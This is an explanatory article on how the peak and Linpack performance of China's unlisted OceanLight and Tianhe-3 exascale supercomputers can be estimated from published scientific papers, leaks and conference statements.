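# Inferring China's unlisted exascale supercomputers from scientific publications

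## How supercomputers are declared, and why two Chinese machines were not

A supercomputer links thousands of processors to work together on one calculation, such as a weather forecast or a simulated nuclear explosion. The fastest are exascale machines, which can perform at least 10^18 floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part) per second. That rate is one exaflops. A petaflops is a thousandth of an exaflops, and a teraflops is a thousandth of a petaflops.

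Around 2021 China began using two exascale supercomputers. OceanLight is the successor to Sunway TaihuLight, and Tianhe-3 is the successor to Tianhe-2. Both predecessors had ranked first on the Top500, the public list of the fastest supercomputers, but the owners of the new machines have never entered them. Outsiders know of them largely through papers by scientists who used them. Jack Dongarra, the University of Tennessee computer scientist who co-founded the Top500, told Ling in *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries* that these papers had given specialists "a general idea of their architectures and capabilities".

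### How a machine gets onto the Top500

The TOP500 project has ranked supercomputers since 1993 and publishes a new list every June and November. Participation is voluntary. To be listed, an owner runs a benchmark program called Linpack and submits the result, along with the manufacturer, site, year of installation, field of use, memory, and number and type of processors. The organisers cross-check their information, contact a random sample of sites, and reserve the right to verify or reject a result. These checks guard against false entries but would not reveal a machine whose owner submitted nothing.

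Linpack solves a dense system of n linear equations in n unknowns, where nearly every unknown appears in every equation. The rules prescribe the method, LU factorisation with partial pivoting, which takes about 2/3 n³ operations. The score is that number divided by the running time. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives an n of 37,647,359 for LineShine, the Chinese machine that has headed the list since June 2026. That is about 3.6 × 10^22 operations, or about four and a half hours on the whole machine at its listed speed. The rules also forbid shortcuts, such as computing in lower precision and correcting the answer afterwards, so that every owner's score counts the same kind of work.

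Owners keep machines off the TOP500 list for various reasons. Blue Waters, a large American research machine at the University of Illinois, never appeared on it, although the machine's existence was public. In *Top problems with the TOP500*, its deputy project director, Kramer (2012), argued that the Linpack test measures one narrow kind of mathematics and tempts centres to buy badly balanced machines. Kramer wrote that the same money could have bought three to four times the theoretical speed, but with very little memory and storage, making Blue Waters much harder for scientists to use. Kramer added that many government and industry sites also abstain and that "we just never hear about them".

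The large AI companies are a more recent example. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) notes that most cloud firms do not compete for a place on the Top500. It cites a study by Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim, which found that Colossus, the AI system of Elon Musk's company xAI, was probably already more powerful than El Capitan, the American government machine that then led the list. Colossus is publicly known and, according to Tech Wire Asia (2026), contains 200,000 AI chips. A machine's absence from the Top500 therefore does not prove that it is secret or that it does not exist.

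### Why one machine has several speeds

Peak performance is the rate a computer could reach if every arithmetic unit worked on every clock cycle. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes it as a "paper computation". In TaihuLight, each node (a unit with its own processor and memory) has 256 small cores that each complete 8 operations per cycle at 1.45 billion cycles per second, which makes 2.97 teraflops. Four managing cores add another 0.09 teraflops per node, so the peak for all 40,960 nodes is 125 petaflops. Outsiders can do the same calculation for an unlisted machine if somebody has published the processor's design and the number of nodes.

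Sustained performance is the speed a real program achieved, and it is always lower than the peak. TaihuLight reached 93 petaflops on Linpack, or 74 per cent of its peak. Among the ten leading systems in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), the ratio runs from 51 per cent for Aurora, an American machine, to 82 per cent for Japan's Fugaku. An unlisted computer with a peak of 1.5 exaflops might therefore score anywhere from about 0.77 to 1.23 exaflops on Linpack, which could put it above or below the exascale threshold.

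A supercomputer's measured speed also depends on the number format. FP64 arithmetic stores each number in 64 bits and keeps roughly 16 significant digits; FP32 keeps about seven and FP16 about three. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory traffic, so a processor can usually handle more of them per second. Many physical simulations need FP64, and the Top500 requires it, but AI training can use FP16 or shorter formats. HPL-MxP, a mixed-precision version of Linpack, does most of its work in short formats and then recovers FP64 accuracy. Another benchmark, HPCG, represents programs that spend most of their time moving data. The LineShine figures published by Dongarra and TOP500 show how widely these measures differ.

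| Figure for LineShine | Format | Exaflops |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | FP16 | 11 |
| HPL-MxP result | Mixed | 7.92 |
| Peak | FP32 | 5.4 |
| Peak | FP64 | 2.7 |
| Linpack result (the Top500 score) | FP64 | 2.198 |
| HPCG result | FP64 | 0.022 |

LineShine can accurately be called either a 2-exaflops or an 11-exaflops machine. Which of two machines is faster can also depend on the test. LineShine scores 2.198 exaflops on Linpack, ahead of El Capitan's 1.809, but 7.92 exaflops on the mixed-precision test, behind El Capitan's 16.7.

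The speed of a scientific program can mislead even more. Dongarra reports a simulation of the human brain that ran on 18,432 LineShine nodes at 24.44 petaflops, about a hundredth of the machine's capacity. Multiplying the node count by the FP64 peak of one node, 120.6 teraflops, gives 2.2 exaflops, which is still about a fifth below the true peak because the program did not use the whole machine.

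### The Gordon Bell Prize

Papers with usable node counts come mainly from the competition for the Gordon Bell Prize, which the Association for Computing Machinery awards every year to scientific programs that run at exceptional speed or scale. Entrants all solve different problems, so the jury has no common benchmark like Linpack and cannot judge a claim of "one exaflops" on its own. It needs to know which machine the team used, how many nodes the program ran on, and which number format it computed in. It also needs to know how the team determined the rate, including whether it took the operation count from hardware counters or calculated it from the algorithm, and whether it timed the whole program or only the fastest part. Entrants usually list these facts in a short table near the start of the paper.

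An owner who declines to enter the Top500 withholds much the same facts. A Top500 entry mostly brings credit to the centre and the state behind it, whereas the prize goes to the scientists, who have careers to build and cannot compete without describing the machine they used. Dongarra counts 14 submissions from LineShine users for the 2026 prizes, six of which became finalists. Still, a team has to describe only the part of the machine it used, and an operator can presumably forbid publication altogether.

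### When China stopped submitting

China took part eagerly in the Top500 ranking until 2018. Tianhe-2 held first place from 2013 to 2015, according to South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*, and TaihuLight held it from June 2016 until June 2018, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China publishes list of its most powerful supercomputers*. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country* relays Dongarra's remark that a top-ten place was "a trophy a country had to boast about".

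Sources disagree by six years about when China stopped submitting benchmark results. insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) says China has not taken part in the benchmark since 2017. Reuters reports that China submitted results until 2023 and calls LineShine the country's first listing in three years. Much of the disagreement disappears when the leading machines are considered separately from the ordinary ones.

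The leading machines have been absent for longer than three years. In June 2022 the two Chinese systems in the top ten were still TaihuLight, by then sixth, and an upgraded Tianhe-2, ninth. OceanLight and Tianhe-3 had been missing since at least November 2021, when The Next Platform wrote that the new list would have included two Chinese exascale systems if China had published its results. Dongarra confirmed to the South China Morning Post the following June that the organisers had received no benchmark runs from either machine (*No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*).

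Smaller Chinese machines seem to have kept joining the list for some time after 2017. Processors from the Chinese firm Hygon appeared on it in November 2018, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). In June 2022 China still had 173 systems on the list, more than any other country, but that count includes old entries and doesn't show whether new ones were being added. That same month, an unnamed Chinese scientist involved with the ranking told the South China Morning Post that the supply of data had "halted indefinitely". DIGITIMES, citing the organisers, reports no new Chinese machines on the June 2023 list, and ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023) found that China was not submitting domestic systems that autumn either. Ordinary submissions probably stopped between mid-2022 and mid-2023, and the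 "three years" in the 2026 news reports probably refers to these submissions. No published account identifies the last list with a new Chinese entry.

China's total has fallen ever since, to 63 systems in November 2024 and 18 in November 2026, the latter figure from Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Machines can drop off the list while still running, because the score needed for 500th place rises with every edition (from 2.66 to 2.86 petaflops between June and November 2026). A country's total therefore falls if it submits few new machines.

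Five systems on the November 2026 list reach one exaflops on Linpack: LineShine (2.198), the American machines El Capitan (1.809), Frontier (1.353) and Aurora (1.012), and Germany's JUPITER Booster (1.000). OceanLight and Tianhe-3 are not among them. China did enter a smaller new system, a China Telecom cloud system, but TOP500 (2026) states that "No other big system from China was reported". TOP500 was less careful in November 2023, two years after OceanLight and Tianhe-3 came into use, when its *Highlights* (2023) called Frontier "the only true exascale machine". That was correct only among machines whose owners had submitted them.

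### The reasons offered

There are many explanations for the silence, but very few come from anyone in a position to know. China's Ministry of Science and Technology, which supervises supercomputing research, did not immediately respond when the South China Morning Post asked in June 2022. The closest thing to an inside account comes from a single source, the unnamed scientist, who blamed "trade frictions" with the United States. The same week, the Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid, printed a commentary warning that companies that did well on the Top500 might end up on an American blacklist and face harsher sanctions. The commentary shows what could be said publicly in China at the time, but it does not document a decision. Zhou Yu, a geographer at Vassar College who studies China's technology industry, told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear whether any order from above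 existed, because some universities were still sending data to ranking bodies.

Most of the rest is conjecture, and much of it comes from Dongarra. In VOA's *Who is the strongest computer in the world?* (2022), Dongarra guessed that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, had made the chips, and that publishing the machines' real performance might prompt Washington to stop TSMC from making them. In the interview with Ling a year later, Dongarra speculated more generally that having the world's number one computer might bring further American restrictions. A later Wall Street Journal report, as summarised by Asia Financial, stated outright that Beijing feared tougher action. insideHPC calls this the "consensus theory". Dongarra's guess is unusually well informed, because Dongarra has visited Chinese centres and received their submissions for years, but these reports repeat one person's opinion and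 should not count as independent confirmations.

Washington put the supercomputing centres in Guangzhou and Tianjin on the Entity List, its export blacklist, in 2015. China still submitted TaihuLight the following year, so sanctions alone did not end participation. By April 2021 the Wuxi centre, which developed OceanLight, was also on the Entity List. Since these centres were already blacklisted, the risk from a Top500 entry was more likely to fall on their suppliers, which supports Dongarra's guess about TSMC. However, the submission form has no question about who manufactured the chips, and LineShine has since entered the Top500 without naming the maker of its processor. An expert could perhaps infer the generation of the chip factory from a machine's speed and power consumption, so the guess remains possible, but there is no direct evidence for it.

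The two Chinese machines are also missing from China's own ranking of its top 100 supercomputers, so a simple boycott of a foreign list is an unlikely explanation. By staying silent, China gave up the chance to be first to exascale, with two machines of different home-grown designs, as The Next Platform pointed out in 2021. Whoever made that choice presumably thought publicity was a considerable risk. LineShine's owners declared their machine in 2026, while American chip controls were still in force, which surprised Addison Snell, head of the supercomputing analyst firm Intersect360 Research. Experts who spoke to Reuters suppose that China now wants recognition for its chip design, but this too is inferred from outside.

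## Statements by insiders and conference speakers

Scientists who publish a simulation have little reason to report their computer's Linpack score, its power consumption or the date it first ran. For OceanLight and Tianhe-3, these facts come from people who discussed the machines, some of them anonymously. The Linpack score matters most, because the peak of about 1.5 exaflops given in later papers does not show whether OceanLight exceeds one exaflops on that test.

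### The October 2021 report

On 26 October 2021 The Next Platform, a trade publication on high-end computing, ran *China Has Already Reached Exascale – On Two Separate Systems*, by Nicole Hemsoth Prickett. The article relied on an anonymous source who lived in the United States but knew about developments in China. According to this source, the Wuxi centre had run Linpack on OceanLight in March 2021, and the machine had a peak of 1.3 exaflops, sustained 1.05 exaflops and drew about 35 megawatts. The source said Tianhe-3 had done almost as well, with the same peak and a sustained rate that the article described only as enough to count as exascale. The article gave no power figure for it. The source also mentioned a programme called Futures, which was meant to produce a 20-exaflops machine by 2025.

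Three weeks later The Next Platform explained how it got the story. A contact at a Chinese facility, one that followers of the Top500 would know, had spoken about the results off the record in April. This person was unhappy that so much engineering work would go unrecognized abroad. The publication then spent several months gathering enough information to publish. So at least two people contributed, and the one in China probably had good access. But outsiders cannot tell whether the American source learned the figures independently or from the same facility, or whether either person had seen the benchmark output.

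The Next Platform also suggested that China might have leaked the results on purpose, to get credit for them without publishing anything that others could check. People behind a deliberate leak would know the true figures, but they would also have a motive to exaggerate them.

### What speakers said in public

Depei Qian, chief scientist of China's national research programme on high-performance computing, had described the targets three years earlier at SC18, an American supercomputing conference. Feldman (2018) reported in *China Spills Details on Exascale Prototypes* that each exascale system was to have a peak of one exaflops, at least 10 petabytes of memory, and an efficiency of at least 30 gigaflops (billion operations per second) per watt. Three prototypes, each with 512 nodes and a peak of just over 3 petaflops, were already running. Qian was in a position to know the plans, but he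 could not yet report results from the exascale systems because they had not been built.

*ISC 2021 Keynote* (Russell, 2021) reports that Thomas Sterling, a professor at Indiana University, told the ISC conference in mid-2021 that he expected the next Sunway machine to have an FP64 peak of one exaflops and a Linpack score of about 700 petaflops. These figures look like projections from TaihuLight. Sterling's machine had twice as many nodes as TaihuLight, twice as many core groups in each processor and arithmetic units twice as wide, at about the same clock rate. Doubling TaihuLight's 125 petaflops three times gives exactly one exaflops, and the expected Linpack score is 70 per cent of that peak, close to TaihuLight's ratio. Somebody in the conference chat correctly objected that the processor would have six core groups instead of eight. Sterling also did not know when the machine would be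 installed, although the anonymous source dates the Linpack run to three months before the keynote, so evidently not every well-connected American specialist had heard the news.

David Kahaner, founder of the Asian Technology Information Program and an analyst of high-performance computing, gave the fullest account by a named speaker. At SC21 in November 2021, he gave the same figures for OceanLight as the October report, but put Tianhe-3 at 1.7 exaflops peak and 1.3 on Linpack. His news of Tianhe-3's first Linpack run was secondhand. Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers* quotes him as saying "We were just told the day before yesterday."

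That remark conflicts with the October report, which already credited Tianhe-3 with an exascale Linpack result. Data Center Dynamics explains that the builders finished the machine only at the end of October, so the earlier figures came from an incomplete system. Kahaner's "first" run would then be the first on the complete machine. This is reasonable, but nobody has published a record of either run.

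Kahaner also expected delays to a third exascale system, a two-exaflops machine that the Chinese company Sugon was to deliver to Shenzhen in 2022, because American sanctions had cut off the technology behind its processor. His prediction proved correct. Shenzhen's exascale machine, LineShine, uses a different processor, and its hardware development began in 2023, according to Dongarra.

Chinese scientists who had used OceanLight also spoke at SC21. The slides for *Enabling and Scaling the HPCG Benchmark on the Newest Generation Sunway Supercomputer* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2021) list more than 108,960 nodes at 14 teraflops each, which implies a peak of about 1.5 exaflops, not 1.3. One slide compares the Linpack scores of the ten leading machines on the June 2021 list, but the presentation gives none for the team's own machine.

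Yutong Lu of Sun Yat-sen University, later the chief designer of LineShine, gave a twelve-minute talk, *Status Report from China* (Lu, 2022), at ISC in May 2022. Its abstract mentions China's "latest supercomputing systems" but names none and gives no figures.

Dongarra has never claimed to have seen Linpack results for either machine. In June 2022 he confirmed that no runs had been submitted, and he told the South China Morning Post that the machines' performance "remains a mystery". After a workshop in Beijing in 2023, he told Ling that the Chinese "have not run the benchmarks", but that three exascale machines might already be operating. By 2024 he was more confident. *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*, a Tom's Hardware summary of his interview with the Wall Street Journal, quotes him as saying that "The Chinese have machines that are faster"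 and reports that they have merely not submitted the results. He still relied on scientific papers and conversations with Chinese colleagues.

Read literally, Dongarra's 2023 remark contradicts the anonymous source. Dongarra may only have meant that the Chinese had made no official run for the list, since the remarks of 2022 and 2024 both concern submission. Builders commonly test a new machine with Linpack, even if they do not plan to publish the score. The remark is a reason for caution about the March 2021 run, but weak evidence that no run took place.

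### How many sources there really are

Data Center Dynamics' *China may already have two exascale supercomputers* and Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese Supercomputers Break Exascale Barrier* quickly repeated the October figures from The Next Platform, without adding a source of their own. Kahaner's figures spread similarly. Data Center Dynamics was still quoting them for Tianhe-3 after the Guangzhou centre unveiled its Tianhe Xingyi system in December 2023.

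Details changed as the story passed between outlets. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers* describes Kahaner's slides and puts Tianhe-3 in Guangzhou. FOSSlife's *Fugaku Retains Official #1 Spot on TOP500* summarises a report on Kahaner by the trade publication HPCwire and puts the machine in Tianjin, about 1,800 kilometres away.

It is less clear whether Kahaner independently confirms the October report. Kahaner's OceanLight figures are identical to those in the report, so they could have come from the same informant or from the article itself. The new figures for Tianhe-3 are better evidence of a separate source. In 2022, insideHPC's *China ‘Seizing’ HPC High Ground, Plans 10 Exascale Systems by 2025* counted Kahaner's statements as corroboration, and HPCwire wrote that multiple sources supported the core of the account.

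Both accounts also mistakenly describe Tianhe-3 as combining Phytium processors with Matrix-2000+ accelerators, whereas later papers point to a single hybrid chip, the MT-3000. The older pairing came from a published paper about a Tianhe-3 prototype, which The Next Platform had covered in April 2021. The shared mistake shows that some of what circulated as inside knowledge was an outdated reading of public documents, so it does not prove that both accounts had the same informant.

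According to Data Center Dynamics, HPCwire also reported that two Chinese systems, benchmarked at about 260 and 315 petaflops, were on the provisional Top500 list in 2019 until their owners withdrew them. Either would have beaten that year's leader, the American machine Summit, which reached 148.6 petaflops. The list's organisers, who are outside China, would presumably know whether the systems were entered and withdrawn.

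### Testing the OceanLight and Tianhe-3 figures

The published figures for both machines rose over time. All are in exaflops.

| Date and origin | OceanLight peak | OceanLight Linpack | Tianhe-3 peak | Tianhe-3 Linpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021, Sterling (expected) | 1.0 | 0.7 | – | – |
| October 2021, anonymous source | 1.3 | 1.05 | 1.3 | "exascale" |
| November 2021, Kahaner | 1.3 | 1.05 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
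| November 2023, The Next Platform (rumoured) | 1.5 | 1.22 | 2.05 | 1.57 |

The source's most basic claim, that OceanLight existed and was working in 2021, was right. Chinese scientists presented results from the whole machine that November.

The peak of 1.3 exaflops is wrong for the finished machine. It may have been right in March 2021 if the centre had installed only part of the system. At 14 teraflops per node, 1.3 exaflops corresponds to about 93,000 nodes, or 85 per cent of the number on the SC21 slides. The centre could also have run the processors at a lower clock rate, or the source could have been misinformed.

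The Linpack score of 1.05 exaflops is believable under any of these explanations, although its ratio to peak performance cannot confirm it. The score is 81 per cent of the peak given by the source. Dongarra gives the same percentage for LineShine and Fugaku, which, like OceanLight, do all their arithmetic on their main processors. TaihuLight reached 74 per cent with an earlier version of OceanLight's design, while Frontier and El Capitan, which rely on graphics hardware, reach 65 and 66 per cent. Against the later peak of 1.5 exaflops, OceanLight's score is 70 per cent, a little below TaihuLight's.

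A quantum simulation on OceanLight had reached 1.2 exaflops in FP32, and Tom's Hardware also questioned how the machine could be barely faster in FP32 than it supposedly was in FP64. This objection depends on the processor having a higher peak in FP32 than in FP64. The processor is faster in FP16, but The Next Platform later reported that its FP32 and FP64 peaks are the same, so the objection fails. The simulation instead casts more doubt on the 1.3-exaflops peak, because 1.2 exaflops would be 92 per cent of that peak, which is very high for a scientific program, but 80 per cent of a 1.5-exaflops peak.

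The higher Linpack scores from 2023 may be recalculations of older figures. The Next Platform called them rumoured and gave no source. Its own estimate of OceanLight's peak was 1.51 exaflops, and multiplying that by the old Linpack-to-peak ratio of 1.05/1.3 gives 1.22, which matches the new Linpack score. For Tianhe-3, multiplying the new peak of 2.05 exaflops by Kahaner's ratio of 1.3/1.7 gives 1.57, which also matches. This does not prove that somebody scaled the old numbers, because a fresh run on a larger machine could produce much the same ratio. Still, the 2023 scores should not count as a second measurement.

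The source was vaguer about Tianhe-3, and probably less accurate. To reach one exaflops with a peak of 1.3, the machine would have to sustain at least 77 per cent of that peak. According to The Next Platform, the designers of the MT-3000 later extrapolated about 75 per cent for a system of 100 cabinets, which would leave the score just short of one exaflops. Kahaner reported a peak of 1.7 exaflops and a score of 1.3. At 75 per cent, that peak gives 1.28, so Kahaner's figures fit the extrapolation better, though no published measurement supports either pair.

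The power figure is the least secure of the OceanLight claims. Dividing 1.05 exaflops by 35 megawatts gives 30 gigaflops per watt, exactly the target Qian announced in 2018. Engineers may well have built the machine to meet that target, or someone may have calculated the power figure from it. That efficiency is at least possible, since it lies between TaihuLight's 6 and LineShine's 52. But neither the reports of Kahaner's talk nor the SC21 slides include a power figure to compare with the 35 megawatts.

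The March 2021 date has somewhat better support, because The Next Platform heard about the results only a month later. An error of a few months would not change much, because OceanLight was working at full scale by November 2021 and the first American exascale machine, Frontier, entered the Top500 in June 2022. China's claim to have been first therefore depends much more on the Linpack score than on the month of the run.

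### The 20-exaflops machine

No public evidence supports the source's prediction of a 20-exaflops supercomputer by 2025. LineShine, still China's fastest entry when Xinhua reported on the November 2026 list, reaches about a ninth of that speed on Linpack. The number format does not explain the gap, because even in lower-precision FP16, LineShine's peak is little more than half of 20 exaflops. A machine with LineShine's efficiency would need about 380 megawatts to reach 20 exaflops on Linpack, nine times as much as LineShine uses. China could have built such a machine without listing it, but no known paper describes work on one.

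The source might also have heard a total for China's whole exascale programme and taken it for one computer, but this is only a guess from arithmetic. According to insideHPC, the Financial Times reported in May 2022 on another presentation by Kahaner, in which he said China aimed to have ten exascale systems by 2025. Ten machines of two exaflops each, the size planned for Shenzhen, would add up to 20 exaflops. Data Center Dynamics' *China may be planning 10 exascale supercomputers by 2025* exaggerated the plan, describing the goal of ten systems as ten systems already in development. By late 2026 public evidence pointed to three Chinese exascale machines, counting OceanLight and Tianhe-3.

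Six Chinese government departments published a plan to raise national computing capacity from 200 to more than 300 exaflops by 2025, according to insideHPC's *China Intends to Exceed 300 Exaflops Aggregate Compute Power by 2025* (2023). The target is a total for computing infrastructure across the country, so it can't be used to confirm or rule out a single 20-exaflops machine.

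## Application papers and the size of OceanLight

Most of what outsiders can calculate about OceanLight comes from scientific papers on other subjects. Readers can use the node counts and efficiencies in these papers to calculate an FP64 peak of about 1.5 exaflops. Some have drawn wrong conclusions from the same papers because they mistook part of the machine for the whole or confused number formats.

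### The quantum-circuit paper

*Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (Liu, Liu et al., 2021) describes the simulation that won the Gordon Bell Prize in November 2021. The simulation was a response to Google's 2019 announcement that its quantum chip Sycamore had taken 200 seconds to do a task that would take the American supercomputer Summit 10,000 years. The task was to draw samples from the output of a random quantum circuit, which is a random series of operations on quantum bits (qubits). This is hard for an ordinary computer because an exact description of n qubits takes 2^n numbers. For 49 qubits in FP64, those numbers fill 8 petabytes of memory.

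The team avoided storing them all at once by representing each operation in the circuit as a small array of numbers, called a tensor. It then multiplied the tensors together until one number remained, which gives the probability of one particular output. The main test circuit had 100 qubits in a 10-by-10 grid and about 40 layers of operations. The team split this calculation into 32^6 pieces, roughly a billion, and gave each piece to a third of a processor. The pieces hardly depend on each other, so the processors spent little time waiting for data, and the speed grew almost in proportion to the number of nodes.

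At full scale the program used 107,520 nodes with 41,932,800 cores. It ran at 1.2 exaflops in FP32 and 4.4 exaflops in mixed precision. The mixed-precision version did some of the calculations in FP16, rescaled numbers that would have become too small for that format, and discarded the results (fewer than 2 per cent) that still went out of range.

The team averaged three runs and counted the operations in two ways. Hardware counters in the processors gave 10 to 20 per cent more operations than a count of the arithmetic instructions in the program. The team used the lower number, so the published speeds are somewhat conservative.

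The Sycamore circuit ran at 60.4 petaflops in FP32, a twentieth of the speed of a similar problem on the same nodes, because it needed much more data for each operation. The mixed-precision version still finished in 304 seconds.

### From the job to the peak

The most useful numbers in the paper are in a table near the end, where Liu and colleagues compare their efficiency with that of earlier simulations. They divide 1.2 exaflops by 1.5 to get 80.0 per cent for FP32, and 4.4 by 5.9 to get 74.6 per cent for mixed precision. The divisors, which they disclosed only to show how well their program ran, are the theoretical peaks of the nodes they used.

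Anyone who knows the rating of one processor can check these peaks. In March 2022, The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech* relayed that rating from a paper on BaGuaLu, a system for training very large language models on OceanLight. It is 14.03 teraflops in either FP64 or FP32, and 55.3 teraflops in FP16. The calculation then runs as follows:

- 107,520 nodes × 390 cores = 41,932,800 cores
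- 107,520 nodes × 14.03 teraflops = 1.51 exaflops in FP64 or FP32
- 107,520 nodes × 55.3 teraflops = 5.95 exaflops in FP16
- 107,520 nodes ÷ 1,024 nodes per cabinet = 105 cabinets

The core count matches the published total exactly, which confirms that each node has one processor and that the total includes all of the processor's cores. The same calculation reveals a misprint in The Next Platform, which at one point gives 107,250 processors instead of 107,520. That would make only 41.83 million cores.

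The FP32 and FP16 peaks agree with the divisors in the efficiency table. In the quantum-circuit paper, Liu and colleagues give a peak of 4.7 teraflops for a third of a processor. That implies 14.1 teraflops for the whole processor, close to the BaGuaLu rating.

The 1.5 exaflops in the efficiency table is an FP32 peak. It is also the FP64 peak if the processor handles both formats at the same speed, as in the BaGuaLu rating. Tom's Hardware's *China's secretive Sunway Pro CPU quadruples performance over its predecessor* instead lists 27.6 teraflops for FP32, twice its FP64 figure. At that rating, the 107,520 nodes would have an FP32 peak of almost 3 exaflops, and the prize-winning program would have been only 40 per cent efficient. The lower FP32 rating is more credible because two teams with access to the machine used it, whereas Tom's Hardware was relaying an outside analysis. Both sources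 put a processor's FP64 peak at about 14 teraflops, so they disagree only about FP32.

The number of cabinets is less certain. The Next Platform assumed that each OceanLight cabinet holds 1,024 nodes, like TaihuLight's, because it believed the new processor fits the old sockets. Dividing the node count by 1,024 gives a whole number, but this is weak evidence because programmers often choose job sizes that divide evenly. If the assumption is wrong, the estimate of floor space would change, but the estimate of peak performance would not.

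Each node has 96 gigabytes of memory, so 107,520 nodes have 10.3 petabytes, just above the 10-petabyte minimum that Qian announced for China's exascale machines in 2018.

### From the processor to the node

The rating of 14.03 teraflops can itself be derived from the design of the processor, the SW26010-Pro. For the compute cores, the calculation works as it does for TaihuLight:

384 cores × 16 operations per cycle × 2.25 billion cycles per second = 13.824 teraflops

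The core count is the best documented of these inputs. Liu and colleagues describe six core groups, each with one managing core and an 8-by-8 grid of compute cores. That makes 390 cores, of which 384 are compute cores. Several later papers describe the same layout.

The 16 operations per cycle follow from the width of the arithmetic units. Fu, Shen and colleagues (2023) state in *Towards Exascale Computation for Turbomachinery Flows* that each compute core works on 512 bits at a time, enough for eight FP64 numbers. The core can multiply and add in a single instruction, which engineers count as two operations per number, for a total of 16. Tom's Hardware gives the same figure, drawing on *China's New(ish) SW26010-Pro Supercomputer at SC23* (clamchowder and Cheese, 2023), an analysis published on the website Chips and Cheese.

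The clock rate also comes from Fu and colleagues, who give 2.25 gigahertz for the compute cores and 2.1 for the managing cores.

The result is 0.2 teraflops below the BaGuaLu rating, probably because it leaves out the managing cores. In TaihuLight, each managing core completes 16 operations per cycle. At that rate, six cores running at 2.1 gigahertz would add 0.202 teraflops and bring the total to 14.026, which rounds to 14.03. The 13.8 teraflops rating thus seems to exclude the managing cores, while the 14.03 rating for the same chip includes them. For 107,520 nodes, including them raises the peak only from 1.49 to 1.51 exaflops.

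The clock rate also provided a nearly blind test of the method. The Next Platform did not know the rate in March 2022, so it started from TaihuLight's processor, which has a peak of 3.06 teraflops at 1.45 gigahertz. With 50 per cent more cores and arithmetic units twice as wide, that chip would reach 9.2 teraflops. To reach 14.03 teraflops, its clock would have to run about 53 per cent faster, at 2.22 gigahertz. The clock rate that Fu and colleagues published 17 months later was just over 1 per cent higher.

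An estimate made before any of the papers appeared shows how much they helped. In February 2021, The Next Platform assumed the same three doublings from TaihuLight as Sterling did a few months later, and also arrived at one exaflops, a third below the estimate made after the papers appeared. Of the three doublings, only the one in the width of the arithmetic units was correct.

All these inputs come from people who had access to the machine or its designers, so their agreement does not rule out an error in the original specification. But a false specification would be hard to maintain, because groups at several Chinese universities have published core counts that fit the original one, and Fu and colleagues include academics at Cambridge, the University of Florida and the University of Illinois, who may not have used the machine themselves.

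The papers contain less information about who made the processor. Liu and colleagues call it "homegrown", which describes the design. The Next Platform says SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, made it on a 14-nanometre process, but gives no source. Dongarra guessed that TSMC had made it.

### Months of delay

Analysts could have made most of these calculations in late November 2021, when the quantum-circuit paper was public and its authors had already won the prize. That month, Kahaner still gave OceanLight's peak as 1.3 exaflops, the figure from the anonymous source, which conflicted with the 1.5 exaflops in the efficiency table.

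The Next Platform covered the prize finalists that autumn but did not notice that three of the six papers contained details of the new processor. It returned to them only when the BaGuaLu paper appeared, and admitted its "chagrin and embarrassment". The numbers were in the body of papers about quantum physics, and reporters had little reason to read that far. This specialist publication had followed the machine since February 2021 and still missed the details for about four months, so people who watch many machines at once will presumably miss more.

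### Other jobs on the same machine

Besides the quantum-circuit paper, two finalists for the 2021 prize used OceanLight. One simulated the hot plasma in a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped fusion reactor, and the other calculated Raman spectra, the patterns of scattered light that chemists use to identify molecules.

The BaGuaLu team, from Tsinghua University, Alibaba and other institutions, used 96,000 nodes to run a model with 14.5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. In *2^1296 Exponentially Complex Quantum Many-Body Simulation via Scalable Deep Learning Method*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2022) used neural networks to find the lowest-energy states of magnetic materials and of a model of high-temperature superconductors. They report 39,546,000 cores, or exactly 101,400 nodes at 390 cores per node.

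The 2022 finalists included a team at the University of Science and Technology of China that simulated 2.5 million atoms in layered metals. According to Data Center Dynamics, the simulation used 28.1 million cores, or about 72,000 nodes.

Two finalists followed in 2023. Fu and colleagues simulated hot gas flowing around turbine blades like those in jet engines. The Next Platform reports that another team, competing for a new climate modelling prize, simulated the volcanic eruption near Tonga with 400 billion particles on 39 million cores.

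The following year, *Kilometer-Level Coupled Modeling Using 40 Million Cores* (2024) described how Duan, Li and colleagues moved a widely used climate model to the machine in about three weeks. Their version divides the atmosphere into cells about 5 kilometres wide and the ocean into cells about 3 kilometres wide.

The table lists the largest runs. Dashes mark number formats that are missing from the press accounts of a paper.

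| Job | Year | Nodes | Format | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum circuit, 100 qubits | 2021 | 107,520 | FP32 | 1.2 exaflops |
| Quantum circuit, 100 qubits | 2021 | 107,520 | FP32 and FP16 | 4.4 exaflops |
| Sycamore circuit | 2021 | 107,520 | FP32 | 60.4 petaflops |
| BaGuaLu language model | 2022 | 96,000 | – | 14.5 trillion parameters |
| Magnets and superconductors | 2022 | 101,400 | FP64 | 72% strong-scaling efficiency |
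| Layered metals | 2022 | about 72,000 | – | 72% parallel efficiency |
| Turbine blades | 2023 | about 58,300 | FP64 | 115.8 petaflops |
| Tonga eruption | 2023 | about 100,000 | – | 80% computational efficiency |
| Climate model | 2024 | 101,800 | FP64 | 222 simulated days per day |

Many teams give no rate in flops. Climate scientists, for example, care how many days of weather the machine can simulate in a day, and the judges accept that as a measure of success. A paper without a flops rate can still reveal the number of nodes.

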